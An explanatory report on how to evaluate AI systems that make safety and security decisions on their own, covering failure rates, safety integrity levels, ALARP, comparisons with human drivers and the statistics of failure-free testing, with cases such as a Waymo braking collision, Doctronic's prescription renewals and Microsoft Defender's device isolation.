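# Evaluating AI systems that make safety and security decisions on their own

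## What it means to delegate a safety or security decision to an AI

An AI system makes a *delegated decision* when its choice takes effect before any person has approved it. Many such decisions matter little, like choosing the next song in a playlist. A *high-consequence system* can cause death, serious injury or the loss of an essential service if it fails. Evaluating one means finding out how often and under which conditions it fails dangerously, and whether that rate is low enough for the authority its owners want to give it. Engineers have long asked these questions about aircraft, railways and power stations. They are harder to answer for AI, largely because much of its behaviour is learned from data rather than set by written rules.

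Three cases show how different these decisions can be. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the street in a school zone. Nobody was in the car, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had come out from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, which left it with at most an eighth of its kinetic energy.

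*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes four AI pilots in Utah, including one in which an AI from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. The patient photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI can send a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) excludes controlled substances, but the list of 192 permitted drugs includes blood thinners, where a wrong renewal could do real harm.

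In the third case, Microsoft Defender, the security software used by the direct-selling company QNET, cut an employee's computer off from the network during an attack. Microsoft says the isolation came 128 seconds after the first alert.

### Inside one braking decision

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, break the work of an autonomous system into a repeating cycle: it senses, understands, decides and acts. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published every step of one such cycle. SMIRK is an emergency-braking program that runs in a driving simulator, and it works like this:

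1. **Sense.** Radar picks up an object ahead, and a camera films the road.
2. **Understand.** The program calculates how long the car would take to hit the object if neither changed course. If the answer is under four seconds, a neural network examines the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. **Decide.** A second network checks whether the image resembles anything in the training data. A short list of rules then throws out absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the combined confidence passes a threshold, the program concludes that a collision with a person is imminent.
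4. **Act.** The car brakes at full force.

At 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK allows for, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds. Recognising, checking and stopping must all happen within that distance. The Santa Monica car had less time, since the child was hidden until the last moment, and a car braking hard slows by 11 mph in less than a second. A remote operator could not have stepped in, and nobody can undo the result of braking too late.

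The other two decisions leave people more room to correct a mistake. Defender spent 102 of its 128 seconds weighing the alerts and only 12 cutting the connection. The isolation expires automatically, and Microsoft's documentation describes an "Undo" command that lets staff release a contained device earlier. They can't recover the time the computer spent offline, which matters more for a hospital's machine than for an office laptop. With a renewal, the pharmacist can refer the case to a physician before handing over the drug, so people may have hours to catch a mistake if someone checks the decision.

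### Misses, false alarms and how to count them

Braking and renewing a prescription are *safety decisions* because their purpose is to prevent harm from accidents, faults or errors. Isolating a computer is a *security decision* because it guards against a deliberate opponent. Evidence about one kind of threat may be irrelevant to the other, even within a single system. The draft standard that Borg and colleagues followed covers foreseeable misuse but not attacks, so their results do not apply to deliberate attempts to fool the camera.

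A *demand* is one occasion on which the system has to decide. The system can make two kinds of error, and either can be fatal. A *miss* is a failure to act when action was needed, and a *false alarm* is an action when none was needed. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard for SMIRK, but noted that the driver could still brake after a miss, whereas the driver would have no chance to counteract a false alarm, which they call "ghost braking". When the car has no driver, as in Santa Monica, there is no driver to correct a miss either.

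For a system that waits for rare events, the natural measure of misses is *failure per demand*, the share of cases requiring action in which it doesn't act. *Failure per hour* suits a system that is in control all the time. Multiplying failure per demand by the number of demands per hour gives failure per hour. Suppose a car needs to brake for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours and fails to do so one time in 100. It then misses a pedestrian once in 100,000 hours. Outside a school, where it has to brake every 10 hours, the same software misses one every 1,000 hours.

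False alarms multiply in a similar way. SMIRK's requirements allow false detections in 0.1% of images. At ten images a second, a detector that ran constantly could produce 36 false detections an hour and still comply. But SMIRK's detector runs only after the radar detects something on a collision course, so its hourly number of false detections depends on how often that happens.

A count of failures is close to useless without a record of exposure, meaning the miles, hours or demands over which the failures occurred. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) report in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that in California test drives between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and those of its rival Zoox only 58 times. But Zoox had driven far less, and its rate per 1,000 miles was 0.593, about seven times Waymo's 0.083.

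### Degrees of delegation

Several arrangements fall between an AI that advises and one that acts unsupervised. They differ in when a person looks at the decision and what that person can still do about it.

| What people do | Example | Delegated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide for themselves, with the AI's advice | A tool that recommends isolating a computer | No |
| Approve each decision before it takes effect | Doctronic's first 250 patients | No |
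| Review every decision afterwards | Doctronic's next 1,000 patients | Yes |
| Review a sample afterwards | Doctronic after that, at 5–10% of renewals a month | Yes |
| Reverse the action if it proves wrong | Defender's isolation of a computer | Yes |
| Nothing, for lack of time | A driverless car's emergency braking | Yes |

The Doctronic rows show the plan. Utah had permitted delegation, but a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request about three months after launch, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

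McDermid and colleagues advise against reading such a table as a scale of rising danger. They doubt that the numbered "levels" of autonomy adopted by the car and rail industries are useful, because a car that shares control with its driver may be riskier than one that drives itself. When control is shared, the driver has to supervise the car and then take over at short notice. The researchers would rather assess the risk of each division of work between person and machine.

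A single system can also hold different degrees of authority for different actions. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose defining these in advance with a "delegation envelope". The AI acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and either hands the matter to a person or does nothing outside it. A security agent might have authority to isolate a computer but not to delete its data. The more severe the possible harm, the more confident the system must be that the action is permitted. Armesto and Kolb add that steps allowed individually can still be forbidden in combination. For example, an employee may draft a payment or approve one, but shouldn't do both for the same payment. Their proposal is conceptual and they have not tested it on a deployed system, but the distinction between acting, asking and handing over is useful regardless of whether the formal theory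 succeeds.

### What a reliability claim has to contain

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability means something only when it comes with a definition of failure, an *operating envelope* (the conditions under which the claim should hold) and the evidence for it. Without these, nobody can check a claim such as "the system is 99% reliable". Their definition of failure includes getting the right answer by using data the AI had no permission to open. They count it as a success when the AI recognises that it lacks the information it needs and passes the case to a person.

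One of SMIRK's results is a good worked example. The program fails to recognise a pedestrian within 50 metres in 0.31% of images, measured on 61,845 simulated images. The requirement was 7% or less. The result is for a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian present.

One missed image hardly matters when the next arrives a tenth of a second later, so Borg and colleagues also counted sequences of five images in which the program missed the pedestrian at least twice. Within 80 metres, they found 239 of these among 101,564 sequences, or 0.24%. This rate meets their requirement, but it is much higher than the single-image results would suggest. The program missed 0.19% of pedestrians in single images at that range, and if those misses had fallen at random, only about four sequences would have contained two or more. Instead, a miss in one image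 tended to be followed by a miss in the next. Multiplying single-image miss rates together would therefore greatly underestimate the risk to a pedestrian.

Changing the envelope changes the miss rate even when the software and the test stay the same. Extending the range from 50 metres to 80 lowers the miss rate from 0.31% of images to 0.18%, because all 193 misses happened within 50 metres and the more distant images only add to the total number of images. A developer could get a better headline figure by choosing the wider range, even though misses at close range leave the least time to recover.

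The same number can support different claims depending on the evidence behind it. The test images behind these numbers contained no children, because the team had kept the simulator's child figures for a separate set of 208,884 images. The first set alone therefore supports no claim about children. Even with both sets, the claim applies only to a simulator whose children are all boys, and it gives no failure rate for a real road.

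Average accuracy omits most of this information, and it depends on the mix of test cases. Pedestrians appeared in 96.9% of SMIRK's first test set, so a program that always answered "pedestrian" would have been right that often, but it would also have braked for every traffic cone. SMIRK's actual network scored 96.0%, above the required 93%, but it made false detections in 0.42% of images, when the limit was 0.1%. It met that limit only after the team added a second network that rejects unfamiliar images.

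An average also counts all errors equally. To correct for this, Pan and colleagues suggest treating risk as roughly the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations. Suppose two systems are each wrong 1% of the time. Every error by the first causes one unit of harm, so its risk is 0.01 per decision. The second is identical except that one in 100 of its errors causes 1,000 units. Its average error causes about 11 units, so its risk is about 0.11 per decision, eleven times that of the first system at the same accuracy.

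Companies' own figures often have gaps of this kind. Microsoft says that Defender isolates a computer only at a confidence threshold it maintains at 99% precision, so about 99 in 100 isolated computers should really be compromised. Precision doesn't account for the attacks that Defender misses. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 cases. Those cases were urgent-care consultations, so the figure doesn't measure how well the AI renews long-term prescriptions, which is the task Utah would rely on it to do.

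### Why learned systems are harder to assess

SMIRK combines conventional software with neural networks. A conventional rule determines when the process starts, by estimating the time to collision from the relative speeds and comparing it with four seconds. An engineer can read that rule, check it against the specification and test it just above and just below the threshold. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so the requirement gives a percentage instead, and the network learns its own criteria from example images.

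McDermid and colleagues see the missing specification as part of a wider problem. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in many details that the request leaves out. An autonomous car has to fill them in without a human's understanding of the world. The problem is smaller when an autonomous system runs in a controlled environment. London's Docklands Light Railway is autonomous and has a good safety record, but barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls its trains, so its designers could list most of the situations it would face.

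Because the system learns its criteria from data, its mistakes also come from the data. SMIRK's excess false detections were cones and spheres that the network misclassified as people. No engineer had programmed this error, and there was no faulty line of code to correct.

Open-ended inputs make it impossible to test every case. SMIRK's operating conditions are about as narrow as they can be on a road, with no other traffic and no bad weather. The team described each encounter by six features, including the pedestrian's speed and angle of approach, and divided each feature into a few broad ranges. That gave 2,430 combinations. They ran 25, chosen so that every pair of values appeared together at least once. Adding four kinds of weather and three levels of light would bring the total to 29,160, and a real street has features that nobody thought to list.

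McDermid and colleagues keep the established methods of safety engineering and add new ones. Looking for single points of failure, for instance, makes as much sense for a learned system as for any other. The established methods fit least well when a system is repaired. An engineer who corrects a conventional rule can often show which other behaviour the change affects. But retraining a network can alter its response to any image, including those it used to get right, so evidence collected before the repair may no longer apply to the system on the road.

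## How the required failure rate is set

Evaluators judge a measured failure rate against the *required failure rate*, the highest rate of dangerous failures that the people responsible for a system will accept. Some regulators set this as a number. Others make companies keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far too much, or ask them to show that a machine is at least as safe as a person doing the same job. A machine that passes under one of these approaches can fail under another.

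### One failure in a billion flight hours

The best-known number comes from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades each way an airliner's systems can fail by the harm it would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a limit for each grade:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort, slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
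| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. It concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every possible hazard to check this was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each an equal share of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

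The famous figure therefore applies to a single type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. It is based on a rough estimate (the 10%) and an assumption (the 100 types of failure). The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe, but warns that the figures are not targets for accident rates.

The FAA also does not accept a calculated probability alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Probabilities suit hazards that can be described statistically, such as parts wearing out. For design mistakes in complex systems, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, a process in which engineers write down every requirement and check the design against it. The process becomes more rigorous as the possible harm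 grows. Development assurance is a poor fit for a pedestrian detector because the detector has no complete written requirement.

### Safety integrity levels

Many industries, including chemicals and machine building, use IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sorts safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. A safety function is a single protective job, such as shutting off steam when the pressure gets too high.

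Functions that face at most one demand a year have limits per demand, according to the instrument maker Pepperl+Fuchs:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Functions that act more often have limits per hour, which PR electronics, another instrument maker, lists as follows:

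| Level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

For a function that has to act once a year, the hourly limits are about as strict as the per-demand limits, even though the numbers are 10,000 times smaller, because a year has 8,760 hours. If the function fails one time in 10, it will fail about once in 88,000 hours, which is close to the upper limit for SIL 1 in the hourly table.

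IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, prohibits setting a target failure rate for a single system below one failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours. The drafters consider these the lowest rates that fairly complex systems can currently achieve, so a hazard that requires a lower rate must be guarded against by more than one system.

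The draft also says that engineers generally cannot calculate the probability of *systematic* failures, which come from mistakes in a design rather than from worn parts. A company may still claim a SIL if it has met all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling such mistakes. Software doesn't wear out, so its SIL largely reflects how carefully people built it.

The draft sorts AI software into classes, broadly by how well existing safety methods suit it. It covers class I. Class II software must also meet a further specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, one part of which was still a committee draft in April 2026. The draft does not cover class III. Voting on IEC's final text (2026) closed on November 13, 2026. The certification firm Nemko notes in Nemko Digital's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* that a 2024 ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety also has no numerical mapping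 between AI and SILs. An engineer may therefore calculate that an AI has to reach SIL 2 and find no agreed way to show that it does.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law relies less on fixed numbers. Employers must reduce risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes its definition from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a mine had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and could leave it in place only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the burden far outweighing the risk.

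This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which supports a safety measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, a measure may be compulsory even when it costs more than it is worth, and the larger the risk, the more an owner may have to spend beyond the benefit. HSE says £1 million is clearly too much to spend on saving five workers from bruised knees, but clearly not too much to spend on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people. It has no formula for the cases in between. Inspectors usually check whether a company follows recognised good practice. A new technology may have none, as is the case for many uses of AI, and the company then has to weigh risk and cost from first principles.

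Fixed limits still have a role. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the usual scheme in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. A risk is unacceptable above an upper limit and broadly acceptable below a lower one. Between the two, it is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces these regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. A company whose risk is well below the upper limit can therefore still have to reduce it further if doing so is cheap.

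### From a tolerable accident to the AI's share

These principles don't directly give a failure rate for an AI, because an AI is usually one protection among several. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant will tolerate one fatal accident in 100,000 years from the whole site, which has ten major hazards. If the owner divides this limit equally, as the British authority did for Concorde, each hazard is allowed one fatal accident in a million years.

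One of the hazards is a distillation column, a tall heated vessel that can burst if its steam supply runs out of control. An AI watches the sensors and shuts off the steam without asking anyone. Its required failure rate follows in five steps:

1. The steam control fails once every two years, so the AI faces 0.5 demands a year.
2. If the AI misses a demand, a relief valve should release the pressure. The valve fails one time in 100.
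3. If the valve fails too, the column bursts. One time in 10, someone is close enough to die.
4. Without the AI, there would be 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005 fatal accidents a year, or one in 2,000 years.
5. The owner will tolerate 0.000001 a year. Dividing this by 0.0005 gives 0.002, so the AI may miss at most two demands in 1,000. That is in the range for SIL 2.

Engineers call this *layer of protection analysis*. In an example from the engineering company ABB, a similar accident is a fire after a distillation column ruptures. The other layers reduce its frequency to one in a million, and a safety system that fails once in 100 demands reduces it to one in 100 million.

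The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the steam control failed five times a year, the AI could miss only two demands in 10,000. The multiplication also assumes the layers fail independently. Suppose residue from the column both clogs the AI's pressure sensor and jams the relief valve in one demand out of 1,000. This fault alone would cause 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00005 fatal accidents a year, 50 times the allowance, even if the AI never made a mistake with good data. The FAA's guidance includes a separate "common mode analysis" to look for such shared causes.

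The AI at the plant has a single job with a clear outcome, but a safety target for a driverless car is much harder to divide among the car's components. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar where safety researchers and engineers agreed that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its learned components. They called for a systematic way to turn a vehicle's safety target into performance requirements for those components, and to work back from component results to the safety of the vehicle. A limit on deaths per hour is hard to convert into the share of images in which a network may miss a pedestrian, because misses can cluster, as they did in Borg and colleagues' braking program.

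### Comparing the AI with the best alternative

A target fixed in advance takes no account of who would make the decision if the AI did not. Under a comparative rule, an organisation should delegate a decision when the expected loss with the AI is lower than with the best available alternative. For each option, over a year:

*expected loss = (misses × average loss per miss) + (false alarms × average loss per false alarm) + harm done by delay*

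Suppose an operator at the plant currently shuts off the steam by hand and fails on 10 demands out of 100. In two of those failures the operator misreads the instruments, and in the other eight the operator understands the problem but reacts too late. A written exam would detect only the two misreadings. Late reactions are already counted as failures here, so delay needs no separate term in the calculation. The AI fails on one demand in 100, which is far better than the operator but five times the rate the target allows.

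With the operator in charge, the column causes a fatal accident once in 20,000 years on average. With the AI in charge, it would cause one every 200,000 years. The target is one in a million years. Neither option meets it, so under the target the owner can't rely on either and has to add more protection or stop using the column. Under the comparative rule, the owner should switch to the AI at once, because each year with the operator carries ten times the risk of a year with the AI.

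The two approaches give different answers because the target is used to decide whether the column may run at all, while the comparison between operator and AI assumes that it will run anyway. If stopping the column is realistic, that option belongs in the comparison too, with the lost production counted against it. The comparative rule is more persuasive for traffic and medical emergencies, which will continue whatever a regulator decides about AI.

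The comparison depends heavily on finding the *best* alternative. If a simple pressure switch did the same job and missed only one demand in 1,000, it would meet the target and miss fewer demands than the AI. The rules can also disagree in the other direction. An AI that missed two demands in 1,000 would just meet the target, but the owner should still choose the switch if its other costs were no higher.

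False alarms can reverse the result. If a fatal burst costs £100 million and, for simplicity, we ignore bursts that kill nobody, the average miss costs £100,000, because one miss in 1,000 ends in a death. The operator's misses then cost £5,000 a year and the AI's £500. But suppose the AI also stops the column needlessly twice a year, while the operator never does. If each needless stop costs £1,000, the AI's total is £2,500 a year, which is still less than the operator's, but if each costs £10,000, the AI's total rises to £20,500, which is more.

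Under ALARP, the owner might have to use the AI even in the second case, where it would cost £20,000 a year in needless shutdowns and remove £4,500 of risk. Someone would have to judge whether a cost of more than four times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. False alarms matter just as much in cyber defence, where they can cut off a working hospital computer.

### At least as safe as which human?

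For driverless cars, the obvious alternative is a human driver. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest one death in 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion for new systems. Like the Concorde figure, this is stated as an absolute rate but is based on the accident record of its time, in this case for cars, trucks, buses and coaches. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

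Later rules use a type of driver as the standard instead. The UN regulations adopted in June 2026 require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, gives the standard as a "competent and careful" driver. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the drafters chose a structured safety argument over a single numerical pass mark.

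Manufacturers have considerable freedom to decide what such a driver would do. A proposed text for the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* of UNECE, the UN commission that oversees the rules, calls the driver "a general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and no method would rank above another. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard by comparing their cars with different versions of this driver.

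Britain has debated the choice in more detail. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, recalls three options that the country's Law Commissions put forward:

- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average driver

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the first option, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. The Department for Transport now proposes that option again. British law already judges human drivers by the same standard, according to the department's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

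The average human crash rate is a lower standard than it may seem, because it includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose such drivers cover 10% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times that of a sober, attentive driver. A self-driving car that only matched the average would make the roads safer when it replaced a drunk driver, but a careful driver who switched to it would face nearly twice the risk of a crash.

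Even "careful and competent" has no agreed meaning. The Department for Transport found no clear definition among the responses to its earlier call for evidence, so it based its draft principles on behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact standard for assessing automated lane-keeping, which would compare the system with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That is surely a higher standard than most people mean by "competent".

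The department expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This is the weakest step in its argument. A driving test works for people partly because an examiner can assume that someone who notices a cyclist on one street will notice one on the next. A learned system may not generalise this way, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will drive elsewhere.

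The department rejected a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, for practical reasons. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term, accident records are less reliable for some regions, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 still requires the principles to aim for better road safety than there would be without the vehicles, and the government must report every year on how the vehicles perform.

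### New kinds of failure and who suffers them

An automated car doesn't drink or get tired, but it may make mistakes that no attentive person would make. The department accepts that automated vehicles may bring different risks and considers it unrealistic to expect no collisions. Under the expected-loss rule, new kinds of mistakes are acceptable as long as total harm falls. Aviation regulators instead set a limit for each type of catastrophic failure, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a new one by pointing to several others it has eliminated.

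Even if the totals look favourable, there is good reason to be cautious about the trade, because a faulty software update can put the same error into every car in a fleet overnight, whereas a drunk driver endangers only the people near one car. An average based on past years would not show this risk.

Totals can also hide a shift in who gets hurt. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity, argues in its response to the government that comparing overall figures for humans and machines can conceal important differences. In a hypothetical case, human drivers on certain roads kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians, who gain least from the new cars, would face 25% more risk.

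It is not clear whether the British draft would allow this. The department writes that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, which would rule it out. But the principle itself is only that manufacturers should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group, and someone could argue that 10 more pedestrian deaths are proportionate to 40 fewer among occupants. The European Union's rules cover the related problem of how a car acts in a single emergency, when it may not put the lives of people inside it ahead of those outside.

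### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

Some respondents to the Department for Transport thought that "careful and competent" was too low a standard given what automated vehicles can do, and feared that the public would not accept it. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which the department cites, partly supports their view. It found that a standard above careful and competent human drivers could significantly increase public support for automated vehicles. Safety regulators can legitimately consider public feeling, and HSE tells its staff that they may need to weigh it when dealing with major hazards. But participants in the government's workshops moderately supported the proposed standard, and were more accepting once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

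Industry respondents opposed a stricter standard because nobody had defined one or shown how to measure it, and because it would go beyond the international rules. One respondent also worried that human drivers would become more aggressive around overcautious cars. The objection about measurement is weaker than it sounds, because "careful and competent" has no settled definition either, and respondents listed many of the same behaviours for the higher standard as for the lower one.

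The department's main argument is that a stricter standard would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. The strength of this argument depends on how many deaths early deployment would prevent and how many it might cause by delaying safer cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year on certain roads, today's automated cars would kill 800, and cars that meet a stricter standard would kill 500 but are five years away. Waiting for the better cars would mean 200 more deaths a year, or 1,000 in total. But if early deployment led to a public backlash that delayed the better cars, each year of that delay would add 300 deaths. A delay of three years and four months would cancel out the 1,000 lives saved by starting early. The consultation gives no estimate of either effect.

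## What testing without failures can prove

Suppose the owner of the chemical plant tests the shutdown AI on 100 simulated steam-control failures, and it shuts off the steam every time. An AI that failed one time in 50, ten times the permitted rate, would still have a 13% chance of passing all 100 tests. Showing that an AI meets a lower permitted rate takes a longer run of tests without a failure.

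### The rule of three

Software can have a probability of failure even though a conventional program does the same thing every time it gets the same input. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), explains that the chance comes from the inputs. Some inputs trigger a fault, and nobody knows which input will arrive next.

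Let p be the probability that a system fails on a demand. If the demands are independent, the chance of n demands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can then find the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3.
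4. Therefore p is about 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. After n clean demands, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. For a failure rate per hour, each hour of operation counts as one demand:

| Clean demands | 95% upper bound | Time for one copy, at one demand an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 14 months |
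| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 114 years |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 1,140 years |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 11,400 years |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 114,000 years |

Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure, takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one copy running day and night about 340,000 years, or 1,000 copies about 340 years.

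The 95% means that a system whose failure rate is exactly at the bound would fail at least once in 95 out of 100 such tests. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be good before the test.

For the shutdown AI, which is allowed to miss two demands in 1,000, the rule requires about 1,500 demands in a row without a miss. Many acceptable systems would fail this test. An AI that missed one demand in 1,000, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time, and one that missed two in 10,000 would still fail about a quarter of the time. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs a system that misses far fewer demands than the requirement allows.

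A test with one miss can still support the claim, but the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the tester would need one miss or fewer in about 2,370 demands. The tester has to choose between the shorter and longer tests in advance, because starting with the shorter one and switching after a miss raises the chance that an AI at the limit passes from 5% to 7.6%.

### Why nobody can test to one in a billion

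Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That is one failure in ten billion hours, ten times stricter than the aviation limit. Waiting for a program that fails at this rate to fail once would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They looked at several ways to shorten the wait.

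As developers fix bugs, they can track how the failure rate falls and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found similar diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so developers fix them first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000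 years of running.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every team. Testing also cannot rule out very rare shared faults. A century of testing would probably not reveal a fault that appeared once in ten million hours.

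Some systems can be tested faster than they run in real life, but not flight control, which handles about ten inputs a second and needs about a tenth of a second to process each. If a system received one input a month and could process it just as quickly, faster testing would shrink the wait for one failure from 1.14 million years to 16 days. The shutdown AI faces a real demand once every two years, so 1,500 demands would take 3,000 years, but simulating them at ten minutes each would take ten days. Someone also has to check whether each response was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than producing the response.

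Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program will keep working. For an assessor who starts with no idea of the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. Its chance of running for another t hours is therefore 50%. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of 9,000 more is only 10%.

How much an assessor can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget, so these results don't set one limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They also noted that requirements had become stricter while the ability to check them had not improved to match. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station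 was allowed at most one failure in 10 million demands, while the one for a proposed newer reactor was allowed at most one in a billion.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Even supporting the upper limit of SIL 4, one failure in 10,000 demands, takes 30,000 demands without a failure.

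### How many miles would be enough

The best-known application of the rule of three is to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

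This is the most favourable case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that they were safer at all. Driving that far would take the same 100 cars more than 500 years. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles, because smaller differences take more data to detect.

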